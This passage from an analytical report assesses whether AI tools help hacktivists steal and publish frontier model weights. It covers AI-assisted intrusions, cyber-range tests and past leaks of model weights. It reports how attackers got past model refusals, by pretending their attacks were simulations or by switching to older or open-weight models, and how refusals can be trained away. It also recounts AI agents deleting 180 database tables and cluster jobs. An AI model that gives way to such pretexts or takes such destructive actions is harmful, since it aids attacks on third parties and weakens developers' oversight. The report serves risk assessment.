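In the Mexican case, the attacker sent more than 1,000 prompts, which led to over 5,000 commands, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Anthropic's Claude Code generated and ran about three-quarters of the remote activity. The attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyze the stolen data and produce 2,597 reports on 305 internal servers, which the attacker then gave to Claude.

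If every command took the same effort, an AI model running 75% of them would have let the attacker do about four times as much as one person could have done alone. The true gain could be smaller, because the model may run ten commands where an expert needs one, and a human still chose the targets. It could be larger if the attacker did not know how to do some of the work.

The size of the theft is less certain. The stolen data reportedly included 195 million identities and tax records, but Mexico has about 130 million people, so the total presumably includes duplicates, companies or people who have died. In *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, Paganini (2026) gave an earlier count of ten agencies and a financial institution. Several agencies denied a breach.

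The campaign lasted longer than Fisher's six weeks inside Hacking Team. But the attacker divided the time among at least nine organisations, so it may have been a series of short intrusions rather than a single sustained one.

Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking cybercriminal group, used an AI agent in the code editor Cursor to carry out its hacks. The victims included a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German garage door manufacturer and a Scottish agency that inspects helicopter landing sites, according to Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals hacked 7 firms using SpaceX's Cursor AI*. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more basic model than Anthropic's best. A researcher at Gambit Security, the Israeli startup that found the chat logs, estimated that the agent made the hackers 30% to 50% faster.

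Working 50% faster would not turn a beginner into an expert. It would have cut Fisher's 100 hours on Hacking Team to about 67. Aur0ra's hackers also had to know what to ask for. Many of the agent's commands failed at first, and the hackers refined their instructions until some worked, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. Reuters couldn't establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins.

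The campaign against online retailers needed far less human work. Its operator, who wrote in Chinese, typed only a few instructions for each target, and three open-source agent programs carried out nearly every stage of the attack. Between 10 and 15 September 2026, the operator launched 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees, according to *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026). Successful break-ins usually took less than a day, and the agents stole details of at least 600,000 unexpired credit cards from two companies.

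The $25 in Sela's title is the average cost per scan across 101 scans for weaknesses, not the cost of a successful break-in, as the Japanese technology site @IT points out in *ECサイトを侵害してカード情報60万件超が流出 複数のAIエージェントが役割分担*. Sela estimated that the operator spent $12,000 to $18,000 on AI models over about seven weeks. Even if the operator had spent all of that on the 27 known breaches, the average cost per breach would have been less than $700, not counting servers or the operator's time.

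The operator could also avoid difficult targets. In some cases the operator skipped shops that ran on the major e-commerce platforms and looked for ones with their own code, according to @IT. Custom code probably has more unnoticed flaws. A hacktivist who wanted the weights of one company's model could not switch to an easier target.

The agents made mistakes that would have ended a secret operation. At a bicycle retailer, a routine that should have deleted only the agent's own working files removed 180 database tables, including the administrators' backups. This may not matter to a credit card thief who has already copied the data, but an intruder who still needed another month inside the network would have given the victim an urgent reason to investigate.

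### What did AI do for FunkSec?

The ransomware group FunkSec aligned itself with the "Free Palestine" movement, and some people linked to it had earlier taken part in hacktivism. Its code showed signs of AI assistance, according to Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025). Its code comments were in perfect English, for example, although members otherwise wrote very basic English. The group also published new versions of its ransomware only days apart, which would be fast for an inexperienced programmer without help.

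FunkSec used AI to build working malware, but its members still lacked experience. One of them asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data. The ransomware repeated some of its functions several times, apparently by mistake, and many of the group's leaks were recycled. FunkSec claimed more victims in December 2024 than any other ransomware group, but Check Point Research suspected the real number was lower.

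FunkSec shows how AI can make a group look more capable than it is. But the models available in 2024 were much weaker than those of 2026, and the group seems to have used AI mainly to write code rather than to carry out attacks. A similar group starting today could do considerably more.

### How reliable are the accounts of these attacks?

The main source for the Mexican, Aur0ra and retail cases is Gambit Security, a security company with a commercial interest in making AI attacks seem alarming. But its evidence was unusually direct, because it studied the attackers' own records. Reuters independently reviewed some of Aur0ra's chats and identified six of the victims.

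For the retail campaign, Sela relied on stolen data found on the operator's server, malicious code on live websites, and the agents' own reports. AI agents sometimes report successes that didn't happen. Sela checked many of the agents' claims against the other evidence and found them accurate, but could not check them all. Records survived for only 48 of the 105 attacks. Counts of the shops with card-stealing code vary, from five in Sela's summary to 19 in @IT's account.

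Gambit could study only attackers who had left records where its researchers could find them. More careful users of AI are missing from the sample, and some of them may be much better at sustained intrusion. Outsiders rarely see an intruder's chat history, so it is also hard to know how many hacktivists use these tools.

In December 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there had been more attacks in November than in the previous six months, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. Cheap AI-assisted attacks could explain such a surge, but so could a few busy gangs or a new flaw in a widely used product, so national figures don't settle whether AI tools can give hacktivists the skill for sustained intrusion.

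### What have controlled tests shown?

Tests avoid some of these problems because the testers can see everything the model does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and directs AI models to attack them. One simulation has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

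AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that in May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in six of ten attempts.

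The simulated network had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm, so a model could succeed without having to avoid detection, the hardest part of a sustained intrusion. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended networks.

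Two OpenAI models have since passed a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes an attack on a fictional research company that had stronger security, and the testers had not planted a way in. The network had separate sections for corporate, management and research systems, and the models had to gain administrative control of the research section.

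GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

This is much better evidence of skill than the 32-step test, because the models had to find attack routes that nobody had prepared. The OpenAI models moved between sections of a network whose designers had tried to block such movement, whereas Fisher reached Hacking Team's separate source-code network through a link that careless administrators had left.

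The test still leaves out much of what a hacktivist would face at an AI company. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, but it did not give them login details. The machines had automatic protection, but no security staff were watching for intruders. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and the models only had to gain control, not copy terabytes of data unnoticed. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

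Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that it could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It was probably more secure than the networks of many past hacktivist victims, including Hacking Team and Aeroflot.

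In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents breached the model-hosting company Hugging Face without human intruders. Unlike AISI's simulations, Hugging Face had real staff and systems. Two OpenAI researchers later called the breach a "watershed moment for computer security as an industry", according to Nisha (2026) in *The Month in Cyber*. But the agents ran on OpenAI's own models and computers, which hacktivists don't have.

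### Can hacktivists get hold of capable models?

Unlike AISI, hacktivists can't normally use the strongest models with the safeguards off. They have to get around a commercial model's refusals, obtain access to a restricted model, or use an open-weight one. Restrictions sometimes fail, as when an online group used Mythos through a contractor's login, but Anthropic could end that access once it found out.

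Refusals delayed the attackers in these cases but did not stop them. The attacker in the Mexican case needed about 40 minutes to get past Claude's restrictions, although Claude continued to resist some requests. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, but the attacker had already taken the data. Aur0ra's hackers falsely claimed that their attacks were part of a simulation, and almost always overcame the few refusals they met.

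Newer models refused the retail operator's requests, so the operator directed the campaign with Claude Opus 4.6, then about seven months old, and used open-weight models for most of the other work. The refusals may have set the operator back by several months of AI progress, but 27 companies still lost control of some of their systems.

In mid-2026 the best open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. On the 32-step attack it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

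The cost would not deter many groups. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at the 32-step attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, compared with about $85 for either version of Claude Opus. People who download an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. However, they need suitable hardware to run it privately, and if they use a hosting company instead, it may be able to read their prompts.

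Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models still lagged by four to seven months, an equivalent would have appeared between August and November. AISI warned against this kind of prediction because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance that open models might not match as quickly. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block hacking requests.

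A patient hacktivist group can wait the few months until a model as good as today's best is free to download. This delay matters less to hacktivists than to criminals competing with other gangs. The delay helps only the targets that use the time to fix their weaknesses.

### What can't AI tools supply?

The AI models in AISI's tests started with a connection to the network they were attacking, which a hacktivist would first have to get. AI can help by writing a convincing message to an employee or finding a software flaw, but it can't give anyone permission to read a model's weights. If a developer requires physical security keys and a second person's approval, the attacker would still need to deceive or gain control over the people who hold the keys and approve access.

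Hackers who use AI tools still make careless mistakes. Aur0ra accidentally left a server open to the internet, and the Mexican attacker left chat logs accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026). A FunkSec member posted screenshots that revealed a location in Algeria and left them up after an associate pointed out the mistake.

Using a commercial model also creates new evidence. The chat history may record the whole attack in order, and a payment may lead investigators to the customer. If they obtain a hacker's AI account, they could immediately get the kind of records that the FBI's informant in LulzSec took months to collect.

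A hacktivist who uses AI agents instead of recruiting five specialists has five fewer potential informants. For sustained intrusion, this could matter more than the speed the agents add.

The hacker still has to decide when to wait, as Fisher did at Hacking Team. An AI agent can move slowly when told to, but it can't stop an impatient group from announcing its success on Telegram. It also can't protect members from arrest once investigators know who and where they are.

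### Does AI turn a lone hacker into a professional team?

AI narrows but doesn't close the gap between RAND's second and third attacker levels. The second (OC2) is a capable individual with several weeks, and the third (OC3) is ten professionals with several months. The Mexican attacker's gain in labour was roughly fourfold, well short of the fortyfold difference between the two levels. The retail operator's agents may have done as much work as ten people on a busy day, but they spread it over many fairly easy targets.

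AI would probably help most with widening access after a break-in, the skill AISI's simulations test. The table starts from the earlier estimates based on RAND's scores for an average technology company. It shows how a lone hacker's chance of completing three steps towards the weights would change if AI made the hacker as good as a professional team at one or two of them.

| Attacker | Deceiving an employee | Widening access | Finding a less secure copy | All three |
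|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hacker | 70% | 50% | 30% | About 10% |
| With AI for widening access | 70% | 90% | 30% | About 19% |
| With AI for deception too | 90% | 90% | 30% | About 24% |
| Professional team | 90% | 90% | 50% | About 40% |

On these figures, AI more than doubles the lone hacker's chance but closes less than half of the gap. The rest of the gap comes from finding a poorly protected copy of the weights. An agent could search for one faster than a person, but that wouldn't help if the developer had no such copy. An attacker at the third level may also have help from an employee, and AI doesn't replace that help.

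The calculation has the same weaknesses as the scores behind it, and some new ones. RAND's experts gave their scores in 2024, when no model could finish AISI's 32-step attack. Professional teams can use AI too, so one working in 2026 might do better than the last row suggests. Nobody has measured how much AI improves a lone hacker's chances against a real company, so the increases in the table are assumptions.

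Speed could matter more for the risk of detection. In the earlier illustration, staff have a 2% daily chance of noticing an intruder, and copying the weights takes 18.5 days. Staff would have about a 70% chance of noticing before the copying finishes if the intruder first spent six weeks exploring the network, but about a 33% chance if an agent explored it in a day.

But an agent may be easier to notice than a careful person because it tries many things quickly, and AISI's 32-step test did not penalise it for setting off alarms. If it is easier to notice, it could lose some or all of the advantage of its speed.

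### How much do defenders gain from AI?

Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, because defenders who have access to the best closed models can use them first. Haigh advised organisations to find and deal with flaws within hours rather than days, which few could do without automation.

Frontier developers should gain more from AI than most defenders. They have their newest models before anyone else and can let their security staff use them without the refusals outsiders get. A hacktivist attacking such a company with a downloaded model would usually have weaker AI than the defenders. The attacker may well have the better tools when the target is a garage door manufacturer or a small online shop.

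A better model helps only if the company uses it on the right systems. For example, Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the AI agent that deleted jobs on one of the company's computer clusters. Developers also depend on suppliers with less money and fewer security staff. An AI-assisted hacktivist would probably have more success stealing customer records from a supplier than model weights from the developer.

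## Why would activists publish stolen weights, and what would follow?

Activists might publish stolen weights to share knowledge, weaken a powerful company, punish it, prove that its security is poor or free the model itself. Publication would serve several of these aims badly. No hacktivists are known to have published a closed frontier model, but three less closely guarded models leaked between 2022 and 2024, one through a break-in and two through people who apparently had legitimate copies. Nobody could take back the leaked copies, and the same would be true of a frontier model, though far fewer people could run it.

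### Which motives would lead to publication?

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists ideology among the reasons for stealing a frontier model. He imagines that hacktivists obsessed with open-source software might release the model online, but considers this very unlikely unless attacking becomes much easier than defending. His doubt is therefore partly about whether hacktivists could get the weights. He also calls the post hastily written.

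Of activists' possible motives, the belief that knowledge should be free has the longest history. In the *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto* (2008), the American programmer Aaron Swartz urged people with access to academic journals to copy the articles and share them. This argument fits weights less well than articles, because a model can carry out tasks in addition to conveying information.

The developer shawwn (2023), who redistributed Meta's language model LLaMA after someone else leaked it, made a similar case to The Verge, saying that the gains from AI would outweigh the harm by at least ten to one. He looked forward to a chatbot that would be "all yours, rather than one company's". But excitement may have mattered as much as principle, since he also found the idea of redistributing the model "too enticing" and left his friends at a party at about 2 a.m. to do it.

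His remark about ownership also fits opposition to corporate power. Publishing the weights would end a company's exclusive control of one model, but the company would keep its staff, computers, customers and work on future products. Banerjee doubts that even a state could undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model, because it would have too few chips. Law-abiding hosting companies would probably refuse to run stolen weights. The main beneficiaries would then be unscrupulous people with a lot of hardware, a poor result for an activist who wants power spread more widely.

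Punishment is a more convincing motive. Phineas Fisher wanted to put Hacking Team out of business and published its source code. But an activist can often punish an AI company with a much smaller theft. Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* reports that a hacker obtained source code showing how Suno, which makes an AI music generator, scraped millions of songs. Suno confirmed the hack but said it had mainly exposed outdated code. Musicians who object to the scraping would learn more from that code than from the weights, which contain no readable list of songs.

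A group that wants to prove a company's security is poor doesn't need to publish the weights either. It could show a journalist the model running on the group's machines, or send the company part of the file to compare with the original. The company might deny a private demonstration more easily than a public file. But if the group published the weights, people might blame its recklessness more than the company's negligence.

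The belief that the model itself should be free is so far only a hypothetical motive for theft. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, but he published conversations with it, not its weights. Publishing the weights would also be an odd way to free a model, since anyone who downloaded them could retrain or delete their copy. Copying the weights would make more sense for someone who wanted to save a model from being retired, but they would not need to publish them.

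Some thieves might not act for a cause. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that attackers at the lower levels usually want money or do it because it seems cool, and that the second motive is surprisingly common. They wouldn't be hacktivists, but publishing the weights would have the same consequences.

### The problem for people who oppose AI

Publishing the weights would spread the technology that opponents of AI want to stop. An activist who fears that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon would be giving that model to everyone, without the developer's safeguards. One who objects to AI-generated art would be giving people a free way to make more of it.

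The case for publishing is that investors might spend less on training if they expected the results to leak, and that a serious theft might persuade a government to regulate. But these effects are uncertain and could take years, while copies of the weights would spread within hours. Activists could get much of the same political benefit by proving the theft without publishing the weights, or by leaking internal documents.

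One group that claimed to oppose AI art attacked people who make it instead. The hackers said such art was "detrimental to the creative industry and should be discouraged", according to 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub*. They distributed a malicious add-on for ComfyUI, a popular program for making AI images, and the add-on appears to have stolen users' passwords. The attack is at least consistent with wanting less AI art, since it could frighten people away from image generators.

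But the cause may have been a pretence. In 2025 a man in California pleaded guilty over the theft of about 1.1 terabytes of Disney's internal data. American prosecutors said he had spread malware through a fake AI art program and posed as a member of NullBulge, an invented Russian hacktivist group. The ComfyUI attackers had used the same name. A stated motive is therefore weak evidence of why someone attacked an AI company or what they would do with its weights.

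### How did the NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu models leak?

The three leaks differ mainly in whether the leaker had to break in.

| | NovelAI, October 2022 | LLaMA, March 2023 | Miqu, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Anime image generator for paying subscribers | Meta's language model for approved researchers | Language model that Mistral had given to early customers |
| Source | An unidentified intruder | Apparently someone with approved access | A customer's employee |
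| Route | Break-in | Breach of trust | Breach of trust |
| Evidence that it was genuine | The developer claimed ownership | The leaked files included a working link to Meta's own copy | Mistral's chief executive confirmed it |
| Company's response | Takedown notices, then its own release of the weights | Takedown notices | A joking request for credit |

NovelAI, an American subscription service, had adapted Stable Diffusion, a published image model from Stability AI, to draw anime. According to Analytics India Magazine's *When Stability AI Went Rogue On Reddit Rampage*, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan extracted the adapted model through an exploit on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. People could then make the same images without subscribing.

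Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, said he believed NovelAI had planned to publish its improvements to Stable Diffusion the following week, according to imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*. He still condemned the theft and refused to support projects that used stolen code. Stability AI's own weights had leaked earlier, after it shared them with academics.

LLaMA apparently leaked without a break-in. Meta gave access case by case to researchers and to people in government and civil society, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Someone then shared the files on 4chan as a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another. shawwn didn't think a Meta employee was responsible, because the torrent contained the kind of download link Meta sent to approved applicants.

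Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted Miqu, a Mistral model, on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer, according to VentureBeat. He said it was an old model that Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2 and distributed "quite openly". He commented that the poster "might consider attribution" but did not demand the model's removal.

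None of these developers guarded its model the way a frontier developer says it guards its weights today. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta had given LLaMA to almost anyone who "asked nicely" and planned to publish it anyway. He didn't consider either language model's leak a major security event. Of the three leaks, NovelAI's most resembles a theft by outside hacktivists, but the intruder took a small adaptation of an already public model. Although the leaks are good evidence of how weights spread, they are weak evidence that outsiders could steal a closed frontier model.

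### How can anyone tell whether leaked weights are real?

A large file labelled as a well-known model's weights may be a damaged copy, meaningless numbers or an open-weight model trained to imitate the original. Outsiders can test it by running the model and sending the same prompts to it and to the developer's official service. If both run with settings that remove randomness and produce identical long answers to hundreds of prompts, the file is very probably genuine. Small differences are harder to interpret, because a compressed copy of the real weights won't always produce the same words as the original.

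Users did this kind of detective work on Miqu. The model expected questions in the same format as Mistral's models, and users guessed that its name stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning compressed. According to The Decoder, it matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most early tests by users. From these clues, users could tell that Miqu was a good model and probably related to Mistral's, but some suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately. Mensch's statement confirmed that the model was Mistral's.

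A developer can check much more easily by comparing the file with its own. If the developer can only send questions to a suspected copy, Banerjee suggests a hidden passphrase. The developer trains the model to respond in an unusual way to a phrase nobody else knows, then types the phrase into the suspected copy. A thief might remove this response by retraining the model, so a failed test wouldn't prove the copy was fake.

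A developer that wants stolen files removed may also have to claim them as its own, which confirms the theft and shows others that the files are worth downloading. Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak when Vice asked about it, but its takedown request called the files an unauthorised distribution of "Meta Properties".

Marks in a leaked copy can also help identify who leaked it. Mensch said the Miqu copy had a watermark. LLaMA's leaker accidentally included the download link, and shawwn expected Meta to find the leaker by comparing that link with the ones it had issued. An outsider who stole the weights directly from the developer's storage might avoid marks meant for customers, but a customer's employee might not know about them.

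### Why can't a developer get its weights back?

Meta could close a download link, but it couldn't delete the copies that people already had. Downloading LLaMA by torrent would have taken shawwn more than 16 hours. He instead used a link that Meta had forgotten to close, which ran at 220 megabytes per second, and he was experimenting with the model within about half an hour. Meta closed the link within two hours of his telling others about it. He put another copy online about 90 minutes after he started work on a replacement, using a storage service that didn't charge for downloads. He assumed that thousands of people then used it.

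Takedown notices work on hosts that obey them, but a torrent has no central copy to remove. GitHub took down at least one LLaMA project after Meta complained, and the head of Hugging Face warned users not to upload the weights. NovelAI's developer was still sending notices nearly eight weeks after the breach. In a notice from 30 November, published by GitHub (2022), the developer complained that one user had distributed its model and code for a second time, and listed 23 copies of the project that other users had made.

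After Claude Code's source code leaked, Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub, but one programmer had already used AI to rewrite the code in other programming languages, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. Nobody can rewrite weights in the same way, but people can retrain them or merge them with another model's, which produces a different file that a search for exact copies would miss.

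NovelAI's leaked weights may have spread through model merging without people noticing. In an online discussion titled *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, the maker of another image model said his model might contain the leaked weights because of the models he had merged into it. He couldn't confirm this because he had forgotten which ones he used. Remaking the model without them would have been expensive.

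NovelAI eventually published the weights itself, describing them as its oldest anime model, for research and personal use. They were online by September 2024, when a user proposed corrections in *Update README.md* (TheFresh, 2024). By then the company had newer models to sell. A frontier developer might likewise lose little money if an old model leaked, but officially releasing a dangerous model wouldn't make it harmless.

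Takedown notices are still worth sending because they make the file harder for casual users to find and discourage legitimate companies from building products on it. Activists would also need somewhere to announce and store the file, and Distributed Denial of Secrets, which vets what it publishes, might well refuse a dangerous model.

### What could people do with a published copy?

People who download a model can train away its refusals. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that one lesson of the LLaMA leak was that "fine-tuned guardrails don't work". A thief who takes only the weights does not get the separate programs that filter dangerous requests and answers, so a stolen copy may be less restricted than the official service even before anyone retrains it.

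Misuse can follow a leak quickly. The image model Stable Diffusion reportedly leaked on 4chan before its release, and users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*. Stable Diffusion was small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card. A frontier language model could do more harm if misused, but fewer people could run it.

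The cost of running a model depends mostly on how many chips its weights need. In 2023 shawwn said that one A100, an Nvidia chip that cost about $2 an hour to rent, could run the largest version of LLaMA. The larger A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At that price, the hypothetical 2-terabyte model from the earlier calculations would cost the following amounts to run.

| Size of the copy | Chips | One hour | 30 days without a break |
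|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 25 | $50 | $36,000 |
| 500 gigabytes, after compression | 7 | $14 | About $10,000 |

These are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Newer chips hold more but cost more to rent. Even so, a volunteer group could afford to run the model for an evening, which is long enough to prove that its copy works. Keeping the model running for months would suit a criminal gang or a company better. The volunteers would also have to rent the chips anonymously, and the rental company might notice what they were running.

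Running a model well also takes some skill, though only one person may need to have it, because everyone else can copy the fixes that person publishes. Many of LLaMA's first users thought it was poor. shawwn blamed Meta's default settings, which made the model repeat itself, and after changing a few of them he thought it was close to GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time. Open-weight models have since led to free software that makes very large models easier to run, though a closed model with an unusual design might not work with that software.

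### How much do open-weight models reduce the damage?

A stolen model is worth less if people can soon download an equally good one legally. Epoch AI, an American research organisation, reportedly estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier in general capability. That gap is at the low end of AISI's range for hacking tasks. Banerjee argues that if the gap is only a couple of months, frontier weights aren't very valuable even to a state that wants to buy them.

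With an average gap of four months between closed and open-weight models, a theft that egress limits stretched to six months might hardly be worth the trouble, because a free model might be just as good by then. A theft that took 18.5 days would give the thief a lead of more than three months, or longer if the developer hadn't yet released the stolen model. The gap can also vary widely by task, since an open-weight model may match a closed one at writing essays long before it does at finding software flaws.

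The risk of misuse depends on what the stolen model can do, even if a better one exists. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that if a model could help somebody do something terrible, he wouldn't care that its developer had a more capable one a few months later. This is the best reason to worry about restricted models being published. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos models over concerns that they could help hackers find and exploit software flaws exceptionally quickly, according to DW. Anthropic could not have withdrawn the models if copies of their weights had already been published.

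Four months is also a long time for an attacker with AI tools. The operator who attacked online retailers compromised at least 27 of them in six days. Defenders could use the time too, and the developer could help by giving them the same model. But small companies often take months to fix known flaws, and a later fix wouldn't recover data thieves had already copied.

Open-weight models also give activists who want AI to be free less reason to steal weights. They can already download models that are nearly as good, improve them and share the results legally. A theft would add a few months' progress and the abilities that a developer has deliberately held back, which are the hardest part of a model to justify giving to everyone.
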